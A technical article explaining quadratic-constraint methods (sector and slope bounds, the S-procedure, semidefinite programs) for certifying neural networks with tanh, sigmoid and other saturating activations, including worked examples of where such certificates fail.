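# Quadratic constraints for sigmoid, tanh and other saturating activations

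## Saturating activations and what a quadratic constraint is

Quadratic constraints are used to prove facts about neural networks. A network applies the same nonlinear function, the activation function, many times. The method replaces each copy of this function with quadratic inequalities that its input and output must satisfy, and the proof then uses only those inequalities. Control engineers developed the technique for feedback systems with nonlinear or uncertain parts, and Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) applied it to neural networks in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*. It works less well for activation functions that flatten out at large inputs, chiefly the hyperbolic tangent and the logistic sigmoid, because an inequality that follows the steep middle of such a curve tends to fit the flat ends badly.

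### Neurons that saturate

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies the activation function to the sum. The sum is the neuron's pre-activation, x, and the function's value is its output, y. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and in a feedforward network each layer receives the outputs of the layer before it.

The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the logistic sigmoid (σ) have the formulas

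tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)

σ(x) = eˣ / (eˣ + 1)

The output of tanh lies strictly between −1 and 1, and that of the sigmoid strictly between 0 and 1. Both curves rise everywhere, most steeply at x = 0, and level off in both directions. This levelling off is called saturation. In terms of the output y, the derivative is 1 − y² for tanh and y(1 − y) for the sigmoid, so the slope goes to zero as y approaches either of its limits.

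| x | tanh(x) | slope of tanh | σ(x) | slope of σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.071 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.99991 | 0.00018 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |

Between x = 2 and x = 5, the output of tanh rises by only 0.036. A neuron whose input stays in that range has a nearly constant output.

Many large networks now use the rectified linear unit instead (ReLU, the function max(0, x)), which never levels off for positive inputs. Saturating functions are still used where a bounded output is useful, as in learned controllers and the gates of recurrent networks. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) analyses a tanh network that corrects the thrust of a docking spacecraft, and *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche,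 2026) analyses one that flies a fixed-wing aircraft. In a recurrent network's gate, a sigmoid output between 0 and 1 can set the share of a stored value that the network keeps.

### Certificates, and why the activation is the hard part

A certificate is a proof that some property holds for every input in a stated set. Testing cannot supply one, because the set usually contains infinitely many inputs. For an image classifier, the set might be all pictures that differ from a given picture by at most ε in each pixel, and the property might be that the label never changes. For the aircraft controller of Khalife and colleagues, which reads 27 measurements, each scaled between −1 and 1, the task is to bound the four control signals over all combinations of measurements.

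Checking a network's outputs over a box of inputs would be easy without activation functions. Each layer would compute weighted sums plus constants, so the whole network would reduce to a single map of the same kind. To find an output's largest value, we would set each input to its upper bound if its coefficient is positive and to its lower bound if it is negative. Activation functions make the set of reachable outputs curved and nonconvex. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) note in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* that the exact check is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm handles all cases in polynomial time.

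Exact verification is harder to guarantee for tanh and the sigmoid than for ReLU. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, so an algorithm that always finishes exists. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) considered networks that may combine ReLU with the sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic activation. They proved that an always-correct, always-terminating verifier for these networks exists if and only if Tarski's exponential function problem has a positive answer. That problem, from the 1950s, asks whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers built from arithmetic, order and the exponential function, and it was still open when they wrote. If a small error ε is acceptable, computing the range of a network's output is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU. Practical certificates for saturating networks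 therefore use approximations that err in a known direction.

### The inequalities that replace the curve

For a single neuron, a quadratic constraint is an inequality of the form

a x² + b xy + c y² + d x + e y + f ≥ 0

that holds for every real x when y is the activation's output at x. Fazlyab and colleagues write it with a symmetric matrix Q: the column vector (x, y, 1), multiplied by Q and then by its own transpose, must give a nonnegative number. They require Q to have eigenvalues of both signs, since a matrix without negative ones would give an inequality that every pair of numbers satisfies and that therefore says nothing about the function. The definition customary in robust control has no entry 1 in the vector. Including it allows linear and constant terms, and with them statements such as 1 − y² ≥ 0, which bounds the output of tanh.

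Take as an example

y(x − y) ≥ 0.

The inequality y(x − y) ≥ 0 holds for y = tanh(x) because y always has the same sign as x and is never larger in size. At x = 2 the left side is 0.964 × 1.036, or about 0.999. The sigmoid violates the inequality at x = 0, where y = 1/2 makes the left side −1/4, so it needs a different constraint.

A quadratic constraint on an activation's input x and output y defines a region of the plane that contains the activation's graph. To certify a network, one replaces each activation function with its constraints, so that the neuron's output can take any value they permit. This relaxed network allows every combination of values that the real network can produce, along with others that it can't. If no allowed combination violates the safety property, the real network can't violate it either.

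A claim can be true of a network even when the constraints are too weak to prove it. Suppose someone tries to prove |y| ≤ 1 for a tanh neuron from y(x − y) ≥ 0 alone. The pair x = 2, y = 1.5 satisfies the constraint, since 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but violates the claim, so the proof fails. The claim is still true, because no tanh neuron outputs 1.5 and the counterexample exists only in the relaxation. When a certificate fails, the network may have a real fault or the constraints may just be too loose, and we can't tell which from the failure alone. The gap between what is true of the network and what the certificate can prove is the certificate's conservatism.

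### Proof by adding inequalities

The S-procedure is the standard way to draw conclusions from the constraints. It proves a quadratic inequality by writing it as a sum of known ones, each multiplied by a nonnegative weight called a multiplier, plus a remainder that is never negative.

One neuron is enough to show it. Suppose that y(x − y) ≥ 0 and that the aim is y² ≤ x², which says that the neuron never enlarges its pre-activation. The identity

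x² − y² = 2 · y(x − y) + (x − y)²

settles the matter. The first term on the right is twice a quantity known to be nonnegative, the second is a square, and so the left side is nonnegative as well. The multiplier is 2. With x = 2 and y = tanh 2 the identity reads 3.071 = 1.997 + 1.073, up to rounding.

The number 2 need not come from a lucky guess. Replace the target with the weaker statement y² ≤ γx² for some constant γ, and write λ for the unknown multiplier. The proof works if the remainder

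γx² − y² − λ · y(x − y) = γx² − λxy + (λ − 1)y²

is nonnegative for all real x and y, whether or not they lie on the curve. For a quadratic form in two variables that happens exactly when λ > 1 and γ ≥ λ² / (4(λ − 1)). Choosing λ = 3 gives γ = 1.125, a correct bound but not the best one. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 2, where γ = 1. No method could improve on that value, because tanh x is almost equal to x near zero.

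Two properties of this small calculation carry over to whole networks. First, any nonnegative multiplier that leaves a nonnegative remainder gives a valid proof, so a poor choice can make the bound looser but not incorrect. Second, the remainder's coefficients, γ, −λ and λ − 1, depend linearly on the unknowns, so finding the best multiplier is a convex problem.

The S-procedure can prove every quadratic inequality that follows from a single quadratic constraint, provided that some point satisfies the constraint strictly. When there are several constraints, it may fail to prove an inequality that follows from them. The analysis can therefore be conservative because the constraints are loose or because the S-procedure misses some of their consequences.

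### From one neuron to a network

Consider a network with one hidden layer, whose input is a vector u. Each pre-activation xᵢ is a weighted sum of the entries of u plus a constant, so the constraint yᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ 0 becomes a quadratic inequality in u and yᵢ. The input set has the same form: if an input uⱼ lies between l and h, then (uⱼ − l)(h − uⱼ) ≥ 0. Now suppose that the claim to prove is that an output f, itself a weighted sum of the yᵢ plus a constant, never exceeds some number d. The proof needs nonnegative multipliers τⱼ and λᵢ for which

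d − f − Σ τⱼ(uⱼ − l)(h − uⱼ) − Σ λᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ 0

for all real values of u and y. For a real run of the network on an allowed input, both sums are nonnegative, and therefore f ≤ d.

A quadratic expression is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its symmetric coefficient matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the smallest provable d is therefore a semidefinite program. Such a program minimises a linear function of some unknowns, subject to the constraint that a symmetric matrix depending linearly on them has no negative eigenvalues. Semidefinite programs are convex, and standard solvers find the best multipliers up to numerical tolerance. The same method works for deeper networks, with the outputs of every layer included as variables.

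Fazlyab and colleagues measured how loose the relaxation is on random ReLU networks with ten inputs. With one hidden layer, their certified upper bound on the output averaged 1.12, compared with a true maximum of 1.07. With two layers, it averaged 2.52, compared with 2.04. The gap grew with depth, at least in the two cases where they could compute the exact maximum.

### How large a network the method can handle

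Semidefinite verifiers are slow on large networks because the matrix has roughly one row for every neuron. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that their running time grows with about the cube of the problem size, so doubling the neurons multiplies the work by about eight. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such verifiers remain impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with the latest solvers and hardware.

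Experiments with tanh networks are even smaller. Khalife and colleagues' largest benchmark network had six layers of 64 neurons, 384 in total. Bounding its outputs took about 378 seconds on average with nine constraints per neuron. Using only two, y(x − y) ≥ 0 and 1 − y² ≥ 0, cut the time to 17.6 seconds but gave looser bounds.

On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, Wang and colleagues could solve their full semidefinite program for a feedback loop containing a network with 60 layers of 50 neurons, but they ran out of memory at 80 layers. They then split the program into pieces whose size does not grow with depth, and some versions of the split method reached 5,000 layers, or 250,000 neurons. The split method gave moderately looser bounds. At 60 layers, the full program showed that the loop magnifies differences between disturbances by a factor of at most 6.41, while the split versions gave upper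 bounds between 6.46 and 7.71.

Another option is to stop searching for the best multipliers. In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) compute multipliers layer by layer from explicit formulas, without a solver. They use these multipliers to bound the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. The bounds are valid for the same reason that λ = 3 gave a valid bound above, but they are generally looser than those of the full program. The formulas require only limits on the activation's slope, which tanh and the sigmoid both satisfy. Syed and Hu ran them on random networks of 100 layers with up to 160 neurons each.

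Linear bound propagation is the usual choice for networks with millions of neurons. It encloses each activation between straight lines and passes the resulting bounds from layer to layer. It is fast, but it bounds each neuron separately, so it doesn't capture how the neurons' values depend on one another. The hybrid method SDP-CROWN captures part of that dependence by adding one parameter per layer. On an image classifier with 65,000 neurons, it certified 63.5% of the test images against small changes measured by Euclidean distance, compared with 2.5% for plain bound propagation. That network used ReLU, and the method's derivation also relies on ReLU, because it uses a few quadratic and linear conditions that describe the ReLU graph exactly. No finite set of such conditions exactly describes the graph of tanh or the sigmoid.

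## Sector and slope bounds for tanh

The inequality y(x − y) ≥ 0 from the worked examples above belongs to a family. An activation function φ satisfies the sector bound [α, β], with α ≤ β, if its output y = φ(x) obeys

(y − αx)(βx − y) ≥ 0

for every real x. The product is nonnegative exactly when y lies between αx and βx, so the graph stays between two lines through the origin with slopes α and β. At x = 0 the left side is −y², which forces φ(0) = 0. Setting α = 0 and β = 1 gives y(x − y) ≥ 0 again. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use this definition and place both tanh and ReLU in the sector [0, 1].

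A neuron in a sector multiplies its input x by a factor between α and β that depends on x. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) rewrites every tanh in a recurrent network this way, with the factor tanh(x)/x. The factor is 1 at the origin (by continuity), 0.482 at x = 2 and 0.200 at x = 5.

The slope bound compares two points of the graph. A function satisfies the slope bound [α, β] if

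α ≤ (φ(x) − φ(x′)) / (x − x′) ≤ β

for all x and x′ that differ. The fraction is the slope of the chord between the two points. With Δx = x − x′ and Δy = φ(x) − φ(x′), the condition becomes

(Δy − αΔx)(βΔx − Δy) ≥ 0,

which is the sector inequality with differences in place of values.

If φ(0) = 0, setting x′ = 0 in the slope bound gives the sector bound. The slope bound also holds for every other x′, so it gives an offset sector with the same two slopes around every point of the curve, while the sector bound gives only the sector centred at the origin.

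A sector bound does not imply a slope bound. The function φ(x) = x sin²x lies in the sector [0, 1] because φ(x)/x = sin²x. It is zero at every multiple of π and touches the line y = x halfway between consecutive multiples. The chord from x = π to x = 3π/2 therefore rises from 0 to 3π/2 and has slope 3. The corresponding chord one period later has slope 5, and the slopes keep growing. The falling chords are equally steep, so the function's slope has no finite upper or lower bound.

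Sector bounds can be enough to prove limits on a network's outputs, because those limits concern one run at a time. A Lipschitz constant compares two runs with different inputs, so it needs the slope bound. Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022) also use the slope bound in *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*, where the controllers define the neurons' outputs by an equation with those outputs on both sides. A sector bound doesn't guarantee that this equation has a unique solution, but a slope bound does when combined with their stability condition.

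### Proof for tanh

The derivative of tanh, 1 − tanh²(x), is greater than 0 and at most 1 for every x. By the mean value theorem, every chord of tanh therefore has a slope between 0 and 1, which proves the slope bound [0, 1]. The sector bound [0, 1] follows because tanh(0) = 0.

Fazlyab and colleagues derive the slope bound with one argument that covers the common activation functions. Each is the derivative of a convex function, so bounds on that function's curvature are also bounds on the activation's slope. For tanh, the convex function is ln cosh x, whose second derivative is again 1 − tanh²(x).

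The derivative equals 1 only where tanh(x) = 0, at the origin. Every chord has a slope below 1, because that slope is the average of the derivative over an interval and the derivative is below 1 everywhere else. However, 1 is still the smallest valid upper bound on the slope, because the chord from −h to h has slope tanh(h)/h, which tends to 1 as h shrinks to 0. This slope is 0.762 for h = 1 and 0.997 for h = 0.1. The same ratio rules out a smaller upper end for the sector.

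At the lower end, neither the derivative nor the ratio tanh(x)/x ever equals 0, but both get arbitrarily close to it. The chord from x = 5 to x = 6 has a slope of about 0.00008. For positive x, the ratio is below 1/x, so a sector with a lower end α > 0 fails as soon as x exceeds 1/α. The derivative shrinks like 4e⁻²ˣ, much faster than the ratio, which shrinks like 1/x. This difference matters when the bounds only have to hold on an interval.

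### Matrix form

Multiplying out twice the sector inequality gives

−2αβx² + 2(α + β)xy − 2y² ≥ 0.

This is the quadratic form in the vector (x, y) with the matrix

```
| −2αβ     α + β |
| α + β     −2   |
```

The factor 2 is there only to avoid fractions. The slope bound uses the same matrix with the vector (Δx, Δy). In the three-entry notation (x, y, 1) of the previous section, the matrix gets a third row and column of zeros.

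The determinant of the constraint matrix is 4αβ − (α + β)² = −(β − α)². It is negative whenever α < β, so the matrix has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, which a useful constraint requires. For tanh, the matrix has entries 0, 1, 1 and −2 and eigenvalues −1 ± √2, or about 0.41 and −2.41.

For a layer of n neurons, each neuron's inequality gets its own multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, and the sum remains nonnegative:

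Σ λᵢ (yᵢ − αᵢxᵢ)(βᵢxᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ 0.

Let Λ, A and B be the diagonal matrices of the λᵢ, αᵢ and βᵢ. The matrix of the layer, as Junnarkar and colleagues write it, is

```
| −2ABΛ      (A + B)Λ |
| (A + B)Λ     −2Λ    |
```

For a tanh layer, the matrix blocks reduce to 0, Λ, Λ and −2Λ. The n diagonal entries of Λ are decision variables in the semidefinite program. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) uses the same matrix for slope bounds and distinguishes layers with slopes in [0, 1] from those with slopes in [−1, 1].

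The substitution z = 2y − x turns the tanh constraint y(x − y) ≥ 0 into z² ≤ x², because x² − z² = 4y(x − y). Control engineers call this a loop transformation. It loses no information, and Junnarkar and colleagues use it to search for a controller's weights and the multipliers in one convex problem.

Replacing the slope interval [0, 1] with [−1, 1] without the change of variable loses the information that tanh never decreases. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* with the function f(u) = φ(μu) − φ(λu), where μ > λ > 0. The best Lipschitz bound for f is μ + λ if we know only that the slopes of φ lie in [−1, 1], but it drops to μ if we know they lie in [0, 1].

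Take μ = 3 and λ = 2, so that the two bounds are 5 and 3. Write Δu for the change of input between two runs, and Δy₁ and Δy₂ for the changes of the two neurons' outputs. The bound 3 follows from the identity

9Δu² − (Δy₁ − Δy₂)² = 2·Δy₁(3Δu − Δy₁) + 3·Δy₂(2Δu − Δy₂) + (3Δu − Δy₁ − Δy₂)² + Δy₂².

The first two terms on the right are the neurons' slope constraints with multipliers 2 and 3, and the other two are squares. So f changes by at most 3 times the change in its input. For φ = tanh the true Lipschitz constant is 1, because both neurons are steepest at u = 0, where their slopes largely cancel. The slope constraints don't depend on where each neuron is steep, so they also hold for tanh(3u) − tanh(2u + 10), whose slope at u = 0 is almost exactly 3 because the second neuron is flat there. Kuang and colleagues attribute much of the looseness of such bounds to the fact that the constraints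 don't account for the neurons' biases.

### Constraints from the shared function

So far each neuron has been treated as if it had a function of its own. In most networks all neurons use the same one, so the points (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ) of two different neurons lie on the same curve. The slope bound applies to the chord between them. For tanh this gives

(yᵢ − yⱼ)((xᵢ − xⱼ) − (yᵢ − yⱼ)) ≥ 0.

Suppose two neurons have pre-activations 1 and 1.1. Their sector bounds allow outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, although tanh can't give such different outputs for inputs this close. The pair constraint excludes this combination because its left side is negative: 0.8 × (−0.1 − 0.8) = −0.72.

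Lemma 2 of Fazlyab and colleagues collects these constraints for all pairs. Each pair gets a multiplier λᵢⱼ ≥ 0, and the weighted sum has the matrix form above with the diagonal Λ replaced by

T = Σ λᵢⱼ (eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ,

where eᵢ is the vector with 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The lemma needs only the slope bound, so it also holds for functions that are not zero at zero.

A network with n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 384-neuron tanh network of Khalife and colleagues would need 73,536 pair multipliers on top of its 384 individual ones, and a network of 10,000 neurons would need about 50 million. In the experiments of Fazlyab and colleagues, pairs within one layer brought no improvement, while pairs across layers tightened the output bounds, especially in deeper networks. Most pairs were redundant, but the researchers could not tell in advance which ones would help. These tests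 all used ReLU, so they are only indirect evidence about tanh.

When φ(0) = 0, the individual and the pair constraints combine into one larger family. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the sum as

yᵀQ(x − y) ≥ 0,

where x and y now stand for the vectors of all pre-activations and outputs. The inequality holds for every function with slopes in [0, 1] and φ(0) = 0 if Q is doubly hyperdominant: its off-diagonal entries are zero or negative, and every row and every column has a nonnegative sum.

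Adding up individual and pair constraints produces only symmetric matrices Q, but the result also covers asymmetric ones, which follow from the rearrangement inequality. Both y and x − y are nondecreasing functions of x, so a neuron with a larger output also has a difference x − y at least as large. The sum of the products yᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) therefore can't increase if the differences are shuffled among the neurons. Each shuffle yields a valid constraint, and passing each difference to the next neuron in a circle of three or more gives an asymmetric Q.

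No matrix Q outside this family works for all functions that have slopes in [0, 1] and pass through the origin. Vahedi Noori and colleagues credit this result to earlier control theory. A tighter description of tanh must therefore use another property of tanh.

### Constraints from oddness

One such property is symmetry. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the graph contains (−xⱼ, −yⱼ) whenever it contains (xⱼ, yⱼ). Applying the slope bound to xᵢ and −xⱼ replaces the differences by sums:

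(yᵢ + yⱼ)((xᵢ + xⱼ) − (yᵢ + yⱼ)) ≥ 0.

When i = j, this constraint is four times the sector constraint, but for two different neurons it adds new information. For example, suppose the pre-activations are 1 and −1.1 and the proposed outputs are 0.9 and −0.1. The sector bounds allow these values, and so does the ordinary pair constraint, whose left side is 1.0 × (2.1 − 1.0) = 1.1. The new constraint excludes them because its left side is negative, 0.8 × (−0.1 − 0.8) = −0.72.

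The new constraints add terms (eᵢ + eⱼ)(eᵢ + eⱼ)ᵀ, whose off-diagonal entries are positive, to the matrix T. With both kinds of pair, the off-diagonal entries of Q may have either sign, provided each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and likewise in its column. Such matrices are called doubly dominant. In *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems*, Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues (2025) give doubly hyperdominant matrices for any repeated function with the slope bound and a zero at the origin, and doubly dominant matrices if the function is also odd.

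These constraints predate their use in machine learning. Fazlyab and colleagues mention the odd case, with tanh as the example, but don't derive it. They cite two robust-control papers, one by D'Amato, Rotea, Megretski and Jönsson (2001) on systems with repeated nonlinearities and one by Kulkarni and Safonov (2002) on multipliers for repeated monotone functions. Control engineers also apply the slope bound to a single neuron at two different times in a feedback loop. Using both pair constraints doubles the number of pair multipliers, to 147,072 for the 384-neuron network.

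Gyotoku and colleagues also studied failed searches for multipliers, in feedback systems whose repeated function may be any function with slopes in [0, 1] and value zero at the origin. When no multiplier proves stability, the dual of the semidefinite program used in the search has a solution. If the matrix in that solution has rank one and meets a sign condition, they can use it to construct a specific function in the class, for example a piecewise linear one, that keeps the system away from the origin forever. The search then failed because the system is not stable for every function in the class, though it may still be stable for tanh.

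### Couplings that invalidate Lipschitz certificates

The pair constraints couple two neurons in the same run of the network. Using the same coupling in a Lipschitz certificate, which compares two runs, can produce false proofs.

The error entered the literature with LipSDP, a widely used method for bounding Lipschitz constants with semidefinite programs. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, took the slope constraint for two runs and let its multiplier matrix T include the pair terms (eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ. With Δ now denoting the change from one run to the other, their lemma requires every pair of neurons to satisfy

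(Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ)((Δxᵢ − Δxⱼ) − (Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ)) ≥ 0.

This inequality doesn't follow from the slope bound, because it involves four points of the graph instead of the two ends of a chord. Saturation gives a counterexample for tanh. If neuron 1's input moves from 0 to 1, its output changes by 0.762, and if neuron 2's input moves from 2 to 4, its output changes by only 0.035. Neuron 2's input changes more but its output changes less, so the left side is 0.726 × (−1 − 0.726), or about −1.25.

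Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed what happens to the certificate. Their network has two tanh neurons and computes

f(u) = tanh(u + 1) − tanh(u − 1) − 0.5,

which stays within 0.085 of the cosine for u between −π/2 and π/2. Its steepest slope is about 0.93. Yet the coupled version of LipSDP certifies every positive number as a Lipschitz bound, however small. In this network a change of input shifts both pre-activations by the same amount, so Δx₁ = Δx₂ and the false constraint reduces to −(Δy₁ − Δy₂)² ≥ 0. That forces Δy₁ = Δy₂. The change of f is the difference between these two quantities, up to sign, so the program concludes that the output never changes.

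The 2019 experiments found that the coupled bounds were almost equal to a lower bound on the true constant. Given the counterexample, that closeness is not evidence that the bounds were valid. The less computationally demanding variants of LipSDP, which use a diagonal T, are unaffected, and Pauli and colleagues restate the theorem for that case. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (2020) follows them in treating the restriction to diagonal matrices as necessary, and ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, adopt it explicitly to avoid the counterexample.

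For tanh, every off-diagonal entry tᵢⱼ must be zero. Let the input of neuron 1 change by a small amount a near the origin, where its output changes by almost exactly a, and let the input of neuron 2 change by b deep in saturation, where its output hardly changes. The sum Σ tᵢⱼ Δyᵢ(Δxⱼ − Δyⱼ) is then approximately t₁₂ab. Since a and b can have the same sign or opposite signs, the sum is nonnegative in all cases only if t₁₂ = 0.

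Which couplings are valid therefore depends on what the variables represent. If they are the actual pre-activations and outputs of one run, a proof about tanh may use every pair constraint above, including the odd ones and all doubly dominant matrices. If they are changes between two runs, this matrix form allows only one nonnegative multiplier per neuron. Couplings also need care when a stability proof measures each neuron from its own equilibrium value, because neurons with different equilibrium points have different shifted functions, so the argument from a shared function no longer applies.

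Richer constraints on changes exist for some activations. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori et al., 2024) characterises all quadratic constraints that the changes of a ReLU layer satisfy, and obtains a better Lipschitz bound than the diagonal form on a small example. The construction relies on ReLU being piecewise linear, so it extends to other piecewise linear activations but does not cover tanh.

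### Other S-shaped activations

The derivation for tanh works for any smooth, increasing activation that levels off at both ends. The upper slope bound β is the largest value of the derivative, and the lower bound is 0 because the curve levels off. If the function passes through the origin, the sector bound [0, β] follows, and β can't be reduced if the curve is steepest there. If it doesn't pass through the origin, as with the sigmoid, the slope bound still holds but the sector needs a different centre. The limits at ±∞ give a range constraint such as 1 − y² ≥ 0. If the function is odd, the constraints with sums xᵢ + xⱼ also apply.

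All four functions in the table are odd and steepest at the origin, so their slope and sector bounds coincide.

| Activation | Derivative | Steepest slope | Value at 0 | Limits | Slope and sector bound | Slope at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x) | 1 − tanh²(x) | 1 | 0 | ±1 | [0, 1] | 0.0099 |
| arctan(x) | 1/(1 + x²) | 1 | 0 | ±π/2 ≈ ±1.571 | [0, 1] | 0.1 |
| softsign, x/(1 + \|x\|) | 1/(1 + \|x\|)² | 1 | 0 | ±1 | [0, 1] | 0.0625 |
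| erf(x) | (2/√π)e^(−x²) | 2/√π ≈ 1.128 | 0 | ±1 | [0, 1.128] | 0.00014 |

The error function erf needs an upper sector bound greater than 1. Its value at x = 0.5 is 0.5205, which lies above the line y = x, so a certificate based on the sector [0, 1] would be invalid. One can also use the rescaled function erf(√π x/2), which has slope 1 at the origin, and absorb the scaling factor into the weights in front of the neuron.

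Tanh, arctan and softsign satisfy the same sector, slope and oddness constraints, so any certificate that uses only these constraints holds for all three, even though arctan is about ten times as steep as tanh at x = 3.

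## The sigmoid's smaller slope and its nonzero value at the origin

The logistic sigmoid has the same S shape as tanh, but its steepest slope is 1/4 instead of 1, and its value at zero is 1/2 instead of 0. Using the smaller slope makes certificates tighter, but several well-known papers do not use it. The nonzero value at the origin matters more, because no sector centred at the origin contains the sigmoid's graph, and a proof that assumes one does can reach false conclusions.

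### The slope bound [0, 1/4]

Completing the square in the sigmoid's derivative, y(1 − y), gives

y(1 − y) = 1/4 − (y − 1/2)².

The right side is at most 1/4, and it equals 1/4 only at y = 1/2, that is, at x = 0. The left side is positive because y lies strictly between 0 and 1. By the mean value theorem every chord has a slope between 0 and 1/4, which in differences reads

Δy(Δx/4 − Δy) ≥ 0.

Neither end of the slope interval [0, 1/4] can be moved inwards. The chord from −h to h has slope tanh(h/2)/(2h), which is 0.231 for h = 1 and 0.2498 for h = 0.1, and tends to 1/4 as h shrinks. The lower end must stay at 0 because the derivative tends to 0 for large x. It shrinks like e⁻ˣ, more slowly than the derivative of tanh. Between x = 5 and x = 6 the sigmoid rises by about 0.0042, roughly 50 times as much as tanh.

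### No sector through the origin

The sigmoid outputs 1/2 at x = 0, so the sector inequality (y − αx)(y − βx) ≤ 0 becomes 1/4 ≤ 0 there and fails for any slopes α and β.

Using steeper lines for the sector doesn't help, because σ(x)/x is unbounded near x = 0. The ratio is 5.25 at x = 0.1, 50.25 at x = 0.01, and about −50 at x = −0.01. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* uses a proof that writes tanh(x) as a bounded factor times x, and this can't be done for an unshifted sigmoid. Fazlyab and colleagues also allow sectors with one infinite slope. For α = −∞ their condition is x(y − βx) ≤ 0, which holds at x = 0 but fails for small positive x, because it requires y ≤ βx there and the sigmoid is above 1/2. An infinite β fails in the same way for small negative x.

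Suppose someone overlooks this and gives the sigmoid the sector inequality y(x/4 − y) ≥ 0, with the right slopes and the wrong centre. Take a single neuron y = σ(u) whose input u lies between −1 and 1, so that 1 − u² ≥ 0. The S-procedure then finds the identity

1/4 − y = (1/8)(1 − u²) + 4 · y(u/4 − y) + (2y − u/4 − 1/4)² + (u − 1)²/16.

The algebra is correct, the multipliers 1/8 and 4 are nonnegative, and the last two terms are squares, so y ≤ 1/4 follows from the constraints. But the neuron's outputs run from 0.269 to 0.731, so all of them violate the certified bound. The solver gives no warning because it checks only that the remainder is nonnegative and never compares the constraint with the activation function. The false constraint excludes the real network's outputs, so the certificate does not apply to that network.

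The false sector also gives wrong results for feedback loops. Let a state evolve by the rule xₖ₊₁ = σ(xₖ). Zero is not an equilibrium, because σ(0) = 0.5. Starting from 0, the state moves to 0.5, then to 0.622 and 0.651, and settles near 0.659. The false sector gives |xₖ₊₁| ≤ |xₖ|/4, which would mean that every starting state converges to 0.

A quick safeguard is to evaluate every constraint at a few actual input-output pairs before passing it to the solver. The pair (0, 1/2) is enough to catch this mistake.

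### Moving the centre of the sector

The slope bound gives an offset sector around any point of the graph, including (0, 1/2):

(y − 1/2)(x/4 + 1/2 − y) ≥ 0.

The sigmoid's graph lies between the horizontal line y = 1/2 and the line y = 1/2 + x/4, which touches the curve at its steepest point. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, include the shift in their definition of a sector. They write φ(0) = λ and use the lines αx + λ and βx + λ, which for the sigmoid gives the bounds above.

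Multiplying out twice the left side gives

xy/2 − 2y² − x/4 + 2y − 1/2 ≥ 0,

which is the quadratic form in the vector (x, y, 1) with the matrix

```
|   0     1/4   −1/8 |
|  1/4    −2      1  |
| −1/8     1    −1/2 |
```

The upper left block is the slope constraint's matrix for α = 0 and β = 1/4. The third row and column, which were zero for tanh, now hold the linear terms −x/4 and 2y and the constant −1/2. These terms require nothing extra, since a verification program already needs the entry 1 for the biases and the input bounds.

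The third column is −1/2 times the second, so the matrix still has rank two. It also still has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, because the shift only changes the output by a constant. For a general sector [α, β] centred at (0, c), the entries of the third column are −c(α + β), 2c and −2c².

With the correct sector, the single-neuron example certifies y ≤ 3/4 using the same multipliers as before, 1/8 and 4. The true maximum is 0.731. Using both sectors together is worse than using the false one alone. For any u between −1 and 1, the false sector allows outputs between 0 and u/4, while the correct one allows outputs between 1/2 and 1/2 + u/4. These ranges never overlap, so no pair (u, y) satisfies both constraints, and the S-procedure can "prove" any bound, including y ≤ −1000. An upper bound that falls without limit during the optimisation is therefore a sign that some constraint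 is false.

Newton and Papachristodoulou describe the single offset sector as very conservative. At x = 4 it allows every output from 0.5 to 1.5, although the sigmoid equals 0.982 there and never exceeds 1. They tighten it with a second sector.

### Rewriting the network with tanh

The sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh. Dividing the numerator and denominator of tanh(x/2) by e⁻ˣᐟ² gives (eˣ − 1)/(eˣ + 1), which equals 2σ(x) − 1. Hence

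σ(x) = 1/2 + (1/2) tanh(x/2).

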